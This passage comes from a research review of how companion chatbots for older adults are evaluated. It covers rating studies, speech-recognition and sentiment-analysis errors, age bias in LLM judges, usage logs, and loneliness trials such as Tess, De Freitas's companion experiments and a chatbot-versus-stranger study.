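Researchers could include a poor version like this one as a check. If raters don't score it lower, the study probably isn't sensitive enough to detect a subtler difference between two good versions.

### More empathetic but no more intelligent

Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, recruited 140 Americans with an average age of 66 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants went through 16 illustrated storyboards with sound, in which a voice assistant called Robin gives an older man, Arthur, reminders and emergency alerts and explains the reasons for them. They gave their ratings as observers, without talking to Robin.

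Each participant heard one of four versions of Robin: high agreeableness, low agreeableness, high extraversion or low extraversion. All four gave Arthur the same facts. When explaining a reminder about the rubbish, the agreeable Robin added, "I thought a reminder now might be helpful," while the disagreeable one told him to "take it out now".

Participants rated the agreeable Robin as more empathetic on the six emotional-responsiveness items of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale. A randomly chosen participant who had heard the agreeable Robin would give a higher empathy rating than one from the other group about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. For intelligence, the figure was about 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Extraversion had no detectable effect on either rating.

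The intelligence result is harder to interpret because 52% of all answers to the intelligence questions were the highest available. Mathur and colleagues ruled out a difference of half a standard deviation or more between the two groups' scores. But this ceiling effect shrinks differences in scores, so people's opinions may have differed by more than that.

The five-point intelligence scale could still register some differences, since participants rated Robin 0.17 points higher when it cited sensor readings than when it cited Arthur's earlier remarks. Mathur and colleagues also directly compared the effects of agreeableness on the two ratings and found that the effect on empathy was significantly larger than the effect on intelligence. Agreeableness therefore probably had little effect on perceived intelligence, though the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

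The intelligence ratings don't seem to be near the top of the scale because the raters were generous in general, since the same people's empathy ratings were typically around 50 out of 100 and varied widely. The intelligence questions may have been too easy to agree with. Harder questions, such as whether Robin would notice that Arthur had misunderstood, would leave more room at the top of the scale.

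The study had no version with medium agreeableness, so it can't show whether warmth helped or bluntness hurt. Participants did not find Robin more empathetic when it drew on Arthur's earlier remarks than when it used sensors. This is only weak evidence about personalisation, because the remembered details were Arthur's, not the participants' own.

### What older people say they want

In *Between reality and delusion*, Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues (2025) let older Swedes talk about anything they liked with Furhat, a GPT-3.5-powered robot head with a projected face. The researchers interviewed the first six participants after they spoke with it in English. All six wanted the robot to learn from their conversations. One wanted it to ask what he thought of a film he had planned to see, and another thought it could remind people of past conversations once they began to forget things.

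Some participants wanted the chatbot to ask how they felt or whether they had slept well. They also wanted it to say something of substance. Four of the six found the conversation superficial, and one complained that it wouldn't name a favourite book. On most measures of sociability, a chatbot scores higher for asking questions, but these participants also expected it to answer questions.

Irfan and colleagues then switched the robot to Swedish, slowed its speech and instructed it to be an empathetic friend who also talks about her own experiences. Another 28 people each talked to this version for about seven minutes, in the workshops on which *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* is based. Their median ratings, from 1 to 5, varied widely by question.

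| Quality | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Likeability | 4 |
| Enjoyment | 4 |
| Memory for the conversation | 3 |
| Sociability | 2 |
| Intention to use | 2 |

Participants in Irfan and colleagues' study generally enjoyed their seven minutes with the robot, but 57% did not want it at home yet. Enjoying a short session with a novelty is evidently not enough to make people want a companion, so asking only about enjoyment would have made the robot look more successful than it was.

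van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit (2025), in *Welzijn.AI*, asked 20 Dutch nursing-home residents, with an average age of 83, to rank seven social qualities for a chatbot that asks about wellbeing. A first place earned seven points and a last place one, so a quality that nobody particularly cared about would get around 80.

| Quality | Points |
|---|---|
| Responding with empathy | 101 |
| Having a distinctive personality | 88 |
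| Building trust | 86 |
| Social skills, such as small talk | 82 |
| Establishing a social relationship, such as greeting the user properly | 77 |
| Being transparent, such as admitting errors | 65 |
| Using natural cues, such as filler words | 60 |

Empathy ranked about third on average, so many residents did not put it first. The ranking as a whole is also fairly weak evidence, because if 20 people ranked seven qualities at random, the totals would be at least this uneven about 5% of the time. Memory was not one of the seven qualities, so the ranking can't show how these residents would have weighed empathy against being remembered, which all six of Irfan and colleagues' first participants wanted.

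The residents also rated the chatbot, but they saw only a static mock-up of its screens with sample conversations. Van Dijk and colleagues counted 54% of the residents' answers on human-likeness and 42% of those on satisfaction as positive. Answers in the middle of the scale counted as not positive, so the other 58% of answers on satisfaction were not necessarily negative. These figures describe first impressions of a design, not the experience of talking to the chatbot.

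### Politeness and forgiveness

Irfan and colleagues' recordings make it possible, as is rare, to check ratings against what happened. In the second study, the robot interrupted people in 24 of the 28 conversations, about three times per conversation on average. Yet 71% of participants (20 people) agreed that it had not interrupted them. Only four participants had conversations without interruptions, so at least 16 of those 20 had been interrupted.

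Some may have been polite to the researchers who had built the robot. Others may have blamed themselves, like the man in the first study who said, "I probably said too long phrases." The researchers' instruction not to speak while a red light was on may also have led some to think they were at fault. The recordings aren't a perfect standard either. A single expert counted the interruptions, and a second coder's labels for disruptions in the conversations agreed poorly with the expert's (0.17 on a statistic related to kappa).

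Politeness can't have affected all the answers equally, because the same people gave low ratings for sociability and intention to use. They seem to have tolerated the robot's behaviour but not wanted it at home. In an interview for the first study, one woman said she would be "very annoyed to have such an idiot robot at home".

Researchers can make polite answers less likely by having someone unconnected with the developers collect the ratings, and by saying truthfully that criticism will help. They can also ask for facts instead of agreement. Kindness is less likely to affect answers to "How many times did it start talking before you had finished?" than to "The robot did not interrupt me". As a check, researchers can give half the participants the opposite statement, "The robot interrupted me". If most people in both groups agree with the statement they are given, they are probably agreeing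 out of habit.

Recruitment can also raise scores. Pozzi and colleagues found volunteers through a promotional video, flyers and word of mouth, and warn that older people who volunteer for a robotics study probably like technology already. In Mathur and colleagues' study, 84% of participants had more than a little experience with voice assistants. Asking participants about their attitudes to technology before the conversation would at least show how favourable to it they already were.

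### Too many questions, and unclear ones

Older participants often have to answer many questions. In the Milan experiment, they rated 25 statements after each of three conversations, 75 in total, in addition to answering the profile and personality questions. Mathur and colleagues asked 35 questions after each of four sets of storyboards, 140 in total. Participants took 29 minutes on average to complete the whole study, which is less than 13 seconds per answer even if they spent no time on the storyboards.

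There is limited evidence that longer sessions with a chatbot lower its ratings. Welch (2023), in *Older adults' experience with virtual conversational agents for health data collection*, had 260 people aged 60 or over answer 21, 30 or 66 health questions from a chatbot. Those asked 66 questions rated the chatbot as less useful than those asked 21, but the groups did not differ in how easy or mentally demanding they found it. The people asked 66 questions may have been bored rather than exhausted, or may have seen less point in the additional questions.

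Tired raters may also give the same answer to every question, which raises Cronbach's alpha, so a high alpha does not prove that they answered carefully. Mathur and colleagues varied the order of the conditions, which stops fatigue from consistently favouring one of them. Researchers who do this can also compare people's first and last sets of ratings to see whether their answers became more uniform. A simpler remedy is to ask fewer questions. A study of companion chatbots could ask everyone the most important ones and give each person a random selection of the rest.

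Some questions are also hard to interpret. One of van Dijk and colleagues' statements about trust was "If this system is reliable, it will yield good results." Someone who thinks the system is hopeless could agree with that. On their satisfaction scale, some word pairs ran from bad to good, such as "boring" to "fun", and others from good to bad, such as "easy" to "hard", so someone who missed the switch would record the opposite of what they thought. The residents also had trouble understanding the icons in the mock-up, and those who didn't understand the screen could only guess whether they would trust it.

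In the Milan experiment, the answers on ease of use and on anxiety were too inconsistent to rely on. Pozzi and colleagues dropped "I find the robot easy to use" because it fitted worst with the other ease-of-use statements, but answers to the rest were still too inconsistent. They used a lenient standard, an average correlation of at least 0.3 between the statements on a topic. For two statements, that corresponds to a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.46, so some of the scales that passed may not have been very reliable either.

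A good way to find unclear questions is to have five or six people in the study's age group answer them aloud and explain what they think each one means. This takes an afternoon and can prevent unclear questions from ruining a study. Irfan and colleagues interviewed people in small groups after the questionnaire about the reasons for their ratings. Such interviews can also expose misunderstandings, but by then it is too late to reword the questions, and people may be reluctant to disagree with the group.

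### Memory problems and relatives' ratings

These difficulties are greater for people with cognitive impairment. Someone who has forgotten the middle of a conversation can't judge it as a whole, and rating agreement with statements on a five-point scale takes a good deal of concentration. The second Ami Chat study suggests that leaving these people out would be a mistake. Difficulty concentrating was associated with a stronger intention to use the chatbot, so some of the people who most want a companion may be among the least able to complete a long questionnaire about it.

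Researchers can ask these users one or two short questions during or immediately after the conversation, such as "Did you enjoy that?" and "Would you like to talk to it again?" Repeating a question in different words a few minutes later shows how stable the answer is. A changed answer may reflect a real change in feeling, but if many answers change, they are too unstable to support conclusions about individuals. Observers can also record visible signs, such as whether the person smiles, answers at length or turns away.

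Researchers can also ask relatives, as in a 2023 cognitive-stimulation study with six older people and their relatives. A daughter may know that her father goes quiet when he is upset, which a stranger would miss. But she is still rating from the outside, and she may want the chatbot to succeed, for instance so that she can worry less about him between visits. Even people who take part in a conversation can misjudge how it felt to someone else. In the study of cancer consultations, oncologists' and patients' ratings of the oncologists' empathy barely correlated.

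Six pairs are far too few to show whether relatives' ratings can stand in for older people's own. If the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.5 in a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. Researchers would need to ask a larger group of older people who can still answer for themselves, along with their relatives, about the same conversations. Relatives may be able to judge whether someone enjoyed a chat but not whether they felt understood. Even then, the results might not apply to people with severe dementia, whose relatives' guesses are hardest to check.

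Until such a study exists, researchers should report relatives' ratings separately and not average them with the older people's own. They should also ask relatives mainly about things they can observe. A daughter knows whether her father has mentioned the chatbot to her this week, but she would have to guess whether he feels that it understands him.

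## Why scores may not carry over to older users

Collecting ratings from older people is slow, so a company with thousands of older users will probably rely on automatic scores. For a voice companion, a speech recogniser turns what the user says into text. A classifier may then label the mood of that text. An LLM judge scores the transcript, and the company averages the scores over many users. A mistake at any step affects the average.

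Scores based on transcripts can miss speech recognition errors. Suppose a voice companion asks an 82-year-old man how he is, and he mumbles, "It's okay." The speech recogniser transcribes this as "Thank you for watching," and the chatbot answers, "You're very welcome!" A sentiment classifier labels his remark positive. The judge has only the transcript, in which a polite reply follows a polite remark, so it gives a good score that raises the average, even though the reply made no sense to the man.

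### Speech recognition

The conversation is fictional, but its recognition error occurred in a real study. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) tested eight speech recognisers on ten Dutch adults aged 65 or over talking to a wellbeing chatbot. Two of the recognisers transcribed the Dutch for "it's okay" as thanks for watching, a phrase that probably comes from the video transcripts in their training data.

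The best of the eight recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, had a word error rate of 6%. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken, here ignoring punctuation and fillers such as "uh". A low rate does not rule out serious errors, because the measure counts all words equally. A faster version of the same recogniser, with a rate of 8%, turned a complaint, "again too complicated", into praise, "yes it is very well".

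A version of Whisper trained further on older Dutch speakers had an error rate of 14%, which was worse than that of the general model, Whisper large-v3. The comparison may favour large-v3 because the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting its output. They also had only 11 minutes of speech and no younger group talking to the same chatbot, so the study can't show how much of the error was due to age.

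Age could plausibly matter, since older voices tend to be quieter, breathier and slower (*Back to Basics*, 2026). *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine speech recognisers on recordings of people in the United States reading from the same set of sentences. The table gives word error rates for five of the recognisers.

| Recogniser | Ages 18–22 | Ages 31–45 | Ages 46–65 |
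|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 4.8% | 8.9% | 11.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.0% | 7.4% | 11.4% |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 5.3% | 9.7% | 11.4% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.8% |

The oldest group had the highest error rate with Whisper and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR, a newer system that passes the audio to a large language model. Granite-Speech has a similar design but did badly with the oldest group, so a developer can't assume that a newer recogniser has closed the gap. The speakers in these recordings are also no older than 65. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) includes ten hours each of English and Chinese speech from older adults, and reports that current recognisers still have a performance gap on this speech.

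Speech recognition errors are much more frequent for people with dementia. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. The average word error rate was about 12% for people with normal cognition, 14% for those with mild impairment and 32% for those with dementia. Cohn and colleagues used two of the smaller versions of the speech recogniser Whisper, and the larger one narrowed the gap. They expect the gap to be wider in spontaneous speech, which is what a companion chatbot has to recognise.

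### Sentiment and mood

Sentiment tools can give a biased label even to a perfect transcript. According to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), Díaz and colleagues found in 2018 that several tools marked terms for old age as negative and often marked terms for youth as positive. Such a tool could therefore rate an older woman who talks cheerfully about her "elderly" neighbours as unhappier than she is. A developer who measures success by users' mood could then think the companion is failing her.

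The problem persisted in 2025. *BTC-SAM* (2025) tested 14 sentiment models and three language models with pairs of sentences that differed only in a word or two, such as "teenager" and "elderly" in a description of a couple drinking tea on their porch. More than one sentiment model mislabelled that pair. The examples do not show how often the fault would affect a real conversation. They also concern only sentiment, so age bias in empathy classifiers is plausible but would need its own test.

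Hesitation may cause errors too. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 111 people in Scotland describing their lives during lockdown. The speakers were aged 21 to 86, with a median age of 62. Three small language models estimated each speaker's anxiety and depression from the transcripts, and the researchers compared these estimates with the speaker's own questionnaire answers.

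One model, Phi-4, cited "erm" more than any other word as evidence of anxiety. Loweimi and colleagues point to earlier work in which older people's hesitations reflected general arousal rather than anxiety. However, they had told the models to look for hesitation markers and had given "erm" as an example, so their prompt was partly at fault. A developer who gives an LLM judge a list of signs of distress could make the same mistake.

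Loweimi and colleagues also compared human transcripts with automatic ones from Whisper, which tends to leave out hesitations. Phi-4's anxiety estimates correlated slightly better with the questionnaires when it used transcripts from the smallest version of Whisper (0.50) than when it used human transcripts (0.47). The researchers suggest that leaving out "erm" corrected the bias. But the correlation fell to 0.43 with the largest version, so chance could explain the improvement.

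Llama 3.1 8B scored every transcript three times. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the consistency of its anxiety scores was 0.75 with human transcripts but only 0.36 with automatic ones that had a 10% word error rate. The other two models stayed close to 0.9 or above. The same recognition errors can therefore make one model's scores much less consistent and barely affect another's, so developers should test any model they use as a judge on automatic transcripts as well as clean ones.

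### Age stereotypes in language models

Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 with 824 questions, each about a text that didn't contain enough information to answer it. One text described a schoolboy and an older man talking in a park, and the question was who had trouble remembering things. GPT-3.5 picked the older man and added that he paused mid-sentence and struggled for words, though neither detail was in the text. Of the 824 answers, 411 relied on a stereotype or assumption about age.

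An LLM judge with the same tendency could misjudge disputes about memory. Suppose a woman of 80 says, "No, I never told you that," after the chatbot mentions a trip to Spain. If the judge can't see the earlier conversations, it can't determine who is right. A judge that associates age with forgetfulness might credit the chatbot with patience even if the chatbot had made up the trip.

GPT-3.5 is an old model. Newer ones may avoid such blunt answers, but they can still express stereotypes in a kinder tone. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 594 short stories by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B about everyday matters such as online banking and making friends. A third of the prompts asked for a story about an older adult, a third asked for one about a younger adult, and the rest gave no age.

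Younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while people of the protagonist's own age did so in only 8%. Some helpers also took over decisions, as in one story where a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." Yet older protagonists solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories, compared with 57% for younger ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. These figures come from another language model's coding of the stories.

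Dewan and colleagues' questions and Sojib and colleagues' stories are too different for a comparison to show how much models have improved. Neither study asked a model to judge a conversation, so biased judging is a plausible but undemonstrated consequence. A developer could test for it by changing only the user's stated age in a set of transcripts, for example from 30 to 80, and checking whether the judging model's scores change.

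### Language models playing older people

Stereotypes could also affect simulated users. In Sojib and colleagues' study, Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur. This suggests that a short instruction such as "an older adult" produces much the same person each time.

Leaving age out of the prompt does not produce a representative mix either. The median protagonist was then 30, and only 15 of the 198 were 60 or over. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, found a somewhat older default when they had five models reply in 100 social situations, with and without a stated identity. The replies without a stated identity were most like those of middle-aged characters. CompanionBench, whose personas are not balanced for age, may therefore contain few older people.

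Detailed profiles should help simulated older users resemble real ones. For *Think Before You Comfort*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 group conversations in Cantonese for cognitive stimulation, a therapy that uses discussion and reminiscence to support people with cognitive impairment. Each virtual older participant had an age, a background, a personality and a description of their cognitive state. The researchers also used real sessions, with identifying details removed, to guide the order and type of the speakers' turns.

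Even so, the scores can be uninformative. Two LLM judges rated several chatbots on eight criteria in 50 of these conversations, and on one criterion both judges gave every chatbot 10.00 out of 10. This may be because the chatbots were all faultless on that criterion or because the judges missed their faults. Jiang and colleagues also report a human evaluation, but the virtual participants can't provide evidence of whether real users would enjoy the session.

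Simulated older users also usually communicate in clean text. A benchmark that relies on such text leaves out speech recognition, the step with the best-documented errors. Researchers could add realistic recognition mistakes to the text and check whether the chatbot detects that something is wrong.

### Patronising replies that seem warm

Patronising speech towards older people, sometimes called elderspeak, includes pet names, exaggerated praise and "we" in place of "you". Suppose a retired accountant tells her chatbot that she has changed her online banking password, and it answers, "Well done, sweetheart! Aren't we clever today?" A sentiment classifier would probably label that reply positive, and a judge asked only about warmth might give it full marks, but the accountant could reasonably find it insulting.

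A judge might miss the insult in elderspeak. Sojib and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which language models expressed less hostility towards older people than humans did, but about as much benevolent ageism, which means treating older people kindly while assuming they are less capable. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison with experts, language models were also poor at spotting dismissive replies. But neither study tested whether judges reward elderspeak, and some may well mark it down.

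The older people in Mathur and colleagues' study found the agreeable voice assistant more empathetic, so removing warmth altogether would be a mistake. A better test would use pairs of replies that are equally friendly and give the same information, but with patronising language in only one. It would then compare older people's ratings with the judge's. Some older people may like being called "dear", so the results should include the spread of ratings as well as the average.

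Sojib and colleagues recommend checking a story for who makes the decisions as well as for tone. The same check would suit companion chatbots. "I've cancelled your walk because it's icy" and "It's icy today. Do you still want to go?" both express concern, but only the second leaves the choice to the user.

### How an average can hide older raters

Suppose nine tenths of a study's raters are younger adults. They prefer chatbot A, while the older raters strongly prefer chatbot B.

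| | Younger raters (90%) | Older raters (10%) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 4.35 |
| Chatbot B | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 4.4 = 4.04 |

Chatbot A leads by 0.31 points overall, although older raters put it 1.4 points behind. An LLM judge that exactly reproduced these overall human averages would also pick A, and comparing its scores with them would show perfect agreement.

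Which chatbot scores higher depends on the mix of raters. Chatbot B would score higher than A if older people made up more than 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.4), or about 26%, of the sample. If 80% of the companion's actual users are older, the developer can weight the ratings to match, which gives A 3.30 and B 4.32.

Weighting works only if there are enough older raters. Ten might be enough to detect a gap as large as 1.4 points, but most real gaps will be smaller. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a study needs about 125 older raters to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.3 points.

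Studies that check LLM judges include few older people. Four students provided the human ratings for ECBench, and only ten of the 109 people in SENSE-7 were over 55. Neither study tested its judge against a large older sample, so their agreement figures can't show how well an LLM judge predicts older people's ratings of companion conversations.

### HUMAINE and the size of age differences

The best evidence that age affects which chatbots people prefer comes from HUMAINE, a study by staff of the recruitment firm Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns, and then picked the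 better one or declared a tie.

Petrova and colleagues ranked the models for each demographic group and measured how far each model's place differed from its overall place. The average shift was 2.8 places by age, compared with 1.5 by political affiliation and 1.3 by ethnicity. Chance is unlikely to explain why age came out highest. It can change the rankings, especially when models' scores are close, but the groups made similar numbers of comparisons, so it should have affected all three figures about equally.

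Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older participants, ranking first in both countries. Older participants also declared ties slightly more often (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

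HUMAINE is only indirect evidence about companion chatbots. Participants typed their messages, about 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and nobody rated empathy. The oldest group starts at 55 and consists of people who take part in paid studies online. Weighting the results to match the census can correct for how many older people took part, but it can't add the views of people who never go online.

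### Differences among older people

A later analysis by the same company, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, suggests that age matters much less. It covers data up to June 2026 and reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge. The ratings were also related to one another in almost the same way among people aged 18 to 34 and those aged 55 and over, which suggests that both groups understood the questions similarly.

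These results are compatible with the shifts in rank. Suppose 52% of younger people and 48% of older people prefer model A to model B. The two groups favour different models, but if they are the same size, age explains only 0.16% of the variation in individual choices. Knowing that someone is 75 would barely help a developer guess which model that person prefers. Age could still matter to a company choosing one model for a million older users, although nearly half of them would have preferred the other model.

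Prolific found much larger differences between styles of judging. Some people preferred one model on almost every quality, while others chose a model despite trusting it less. In the most often compared pairs of models, a model's share of wins varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles. However, Prolific worked out the styles from these same ratings, so the styles describe people's choices but can't yet predict them.

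Speech recognition accuracy also varies widely among older people. In Cohn and colleagues' study, age had no significant effect on errors once the analysis included cognitive status, although all the participants were older adults. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that word error rates for older Dutch speakers reading aloud ranged from 17.0% in one region to 35.7% in another, perhaps because older people tend to have stronger regional accents. Older voices are not always the hardest to recognise. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports that the youngest group generally had the most errors in the recordings analysed, though the age bands differed between sets of recordings.

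A single score for "users over 65" could therefore hide as much variation as a single score for all users. Researchers should also record hearing, cognitive status, accent and experience with technology, and check whether the automatic scores are less accurate for some of these groups. A small sample can't be divided into that many groups, but researchers can still listen to the recordings with the lowest and highest scores, and the highest would include the man whose "It's okay" was transcribed as "Thank you for watching".

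## Home deployments and loneliness trials

Developers can also study what people do instead of asking for ratings. They can put a companion in older people's homes and log every exchange, which records weeks of ordinary life rather than a few minutes in a laboratory. Someone who talks to a companion every day for ten weeks is presumably getting something from it, though not necessarily company.

### Failed commands in the usage logs

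*Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than eight years of home studies with over 100 participants. It was released in November 2026 ahead of a January 2027 conference. In one group of studies, 26 pairs, each an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, had a Google Home voice assistant for ten weeks. The logs contained 9,328 interactions, or about five per household per day. An interaction was any command from a user, including one that took effect later, such as an alarm. The researchers judged each deployment by comparing its count with those of earlier ones.

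The interviews didn't always match the usage counts. Some people with high usage were unhappy because they had been repeating commands that the assistant kept failing to carry out, and each failure was logged as an interaction. The assistant recognised only a limited set of phrasings, while older adults tended to speak to it as they would to a person. One user mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, and the assistant replied, "I don't know how to help with that."

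For 20 weeks, seven of the pairs also tried a medication reminder that checked whether they had taken their pills. About 38% of their interactions came from misunderstandings, such as when people repeated themselves, explained that their schedule had changed or asked why the reminder had come. With only seven households, one or two confused users could account for much of that figure.

The number of interactions can fall when a chatbot improves. Suppose a household has 100 interactions a month, and 38 of them are attempts to clear up misunderstandings. If the developers fix every misunderstanding, the count falls to 62, and a researcher who equates use with success will conclude that interest has dropped by more than a third.

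Counts can also miss benefits. Care partners set up most of the personalised functions, such as reminders, so an assistant could help someone with cognitive impairment whose own count was zero because they never spoke to it.

These results come from assistants that predate large language models and could not remember earlier conversations or hold an open-ended one. Zubatiy and colleagues are now testing a language-model assistant called Robin with older people living independently in an assisted-living community. Mathur and colleagues used the same name in their storyboards. The deployment is at an early stage and has produced more questions than results.

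Robin starts conversations twice a day, at times the user chooses, with news such as the weather and the community's activities. If it announces that the choir has moved to three o'clock and the user doesn't reply, the log shows zero interactions, whether she heard the news and needed nothing more or was out of the room. Other conversations with Robin have lasted more than five minutes and run to dozens of turns, but length doesn't prove quality either. A former English teacher compared Robin's discussion of her book to "a student who used SparkNotes", a brand of study guide.

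Zubatiy and colleagues recommend giving users' accounts more weight than counts, and now speak to participants weekly instead of only at the end. That is sensible, though people may be too polite to complain to researchers they speak to every week. A researcher could also label a random sample of logged exchanges as successful or as attempts at repair. With 200 exchanges, the estimated share of repairs would typically be within about seven percentage points of the true share. The estimate would be somewhat less accurate if a few households produced most of the errors.

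### A score of 8.67 from a tenth of the participants

Satisfaction scores don't count a complaint as use, but they leave out people who stopped using the chatbot before it asked for a rating. In *Bonding With Bot*, Dosovitsky and Bunge (2021) studied Tess, a chatbot that teaches coping skills and offers support. Facebook advertisements asked people whether they were feeling lonely, and 7,099 adults in the United States and Canada agreed to take part. Tess asked some of them how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to recommend it to a friend or colleague. The average score was 8.67, and more than half were 10.

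Only 720 people, about 10% of those who had agreed to take part, gave a usable numerical answer, and 766 (11%) explained their answer in a comment. Tess asked the question at least four days after the first conversation, and only if the person had finished certain conversations. The results therefore leave out people who stopped early, whether because they found Tess useless or because they learned a breathing exercise, felt better and had no reason to return.

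The average is weak evidence about all 7,099 people. The true figure would be 0.9 if everyone who didn't give a score would have given 0, and 9.9 if they would all have given 10. Neither extreme is likely, but an average of 5 among the missing people, which is quite plausible for an app they barely used, would bring the overall average down to 5.4. SENSE-7 had a milder form of this problem because it left out people who didn't finish.

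Tess was meant for adults and older adults, but of the 544 respondents who gave their age, 179 were over 60 and only 14 were over 75. The high average therefore gives almost no information about people in their eighties.

Dosovitsky and Bunge acknowledge that the question suited lonely people badly. Some users replied that they had no friends to recommend Tess to, and one worried that a friend would think they were crazy for talking to a machine. Either reason could lead someone who highly valued the chatbot to give it a low score. Other users may have been too generous because Tess was asking them to rate it. One explained a score with "You deserve it you good kind person we need more like you."

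The comments were more informative than the average. One user wanted Tess to remember earlier conversations, and others said that it misunderstood them or gave vague answers. Researchers would have to contact a random sample of the people who had stopped using the chatbot to find out what they thought. Even 100 replies from them would probably be more useful than another 700 from people who had kept using it.

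### Feeling heard for 15 minutes

People may also enjoy a companion without becoming less lonely. Zhang and Qin (2026) note in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* that many studies of digital health technology focus on usability and acceptance instead of measuring loneliness.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured loneliness directly in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a series of experiments since published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In one, 1,381 people with an average age of about 40 each spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One was a caring companion, one was a general assistant told to stay unemotional, and one could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants rated their loneliness before and after the conversation, then how heard they felt and how well the chatbot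 had performed, all on scales that ran to 100.

| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness | Feeling heard | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 8.7 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| General assistant | 2.1 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited assistant | −0.5 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the general assistant did. De Freitas and colleagues used mediation analysis to see what might explain the gap. For a quality such as feeling heard, they multiplied the difference between the two chatbots' ratings by how much loneliness fell for each extra rating point, among people who had used the same chatbot and rated it equally on the other quality.

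The companion scored 45.8 points higher than the general assistant on feeling heard. Each of those points was associated with a fall in loneliness of about 0.13 points, so feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of the companion's advantage in reducing loneliness. The companion also scored 13.3 points higher on performance, where each point was associated with a fall of about 0.09, or 1.2 points in total. Feeling heard therefore accounted for about five times as much of the advantage as performance did. (The working paper's text gives 2.7 points for performance, but it appears to swap the performance results for the two assistants, since 2.7 fits only the much larger gap between the companion and the limited assistant.)

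De Freitas and colleagues provide the best evidence that perceived empathy matters for loneliness, but it is weaker than their evidence that the companion reduced loneliness. They randomly assigned the chatbots, so the companion caused the larger fall in loneliness. Feeling heard couldn't be randomly assigned, and participants reported it at the same time as their loneliness. Someone whose mood had lifted for another reason, such as a funny exchange, may have rated the chatbot as a better listener.

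In another of their experiments, which lasted a week, one group spent 15 minutes a day talking to a companion with a memory, and a control group only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a session. Over the week it fell by only about 0.9 points a day, so roughly five of those 5.9 points had returned by the next session.

The control group's loneliness also fell, by about 1.4 points a day, although its members had talked to nobody. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt like someone checking in. On most days, the companion's users were still less lonely than the control group after each session. But their loneliness did not decline faster from day to day than the control group's, so there is no sign that the relief built up.

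### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues looked for a more lasting change. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to the University of British Columbia's account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some chatted with Sam, an AI friend designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Others texted a fellow first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. All completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire on feeling left out or lacking companionship, before the study and on day 15.

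Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam did no better than journaling at reducing loneliness, even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students who chatted with Sam were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who journaled. A researcher who had scored the transcripts for empathy, or asked students how they felt straight after a chat, would have had good reason to expect Sam to reduce loneliness.

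404 Media reports that students sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was Sam or a person, so the amount of use would not have predicted the result either.

Li thinks Sam may have done less to reduce loneliness because students had less chance to give support as well as receive it. Students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end, and points out that a new acquaintance can also invite someone to a study group.

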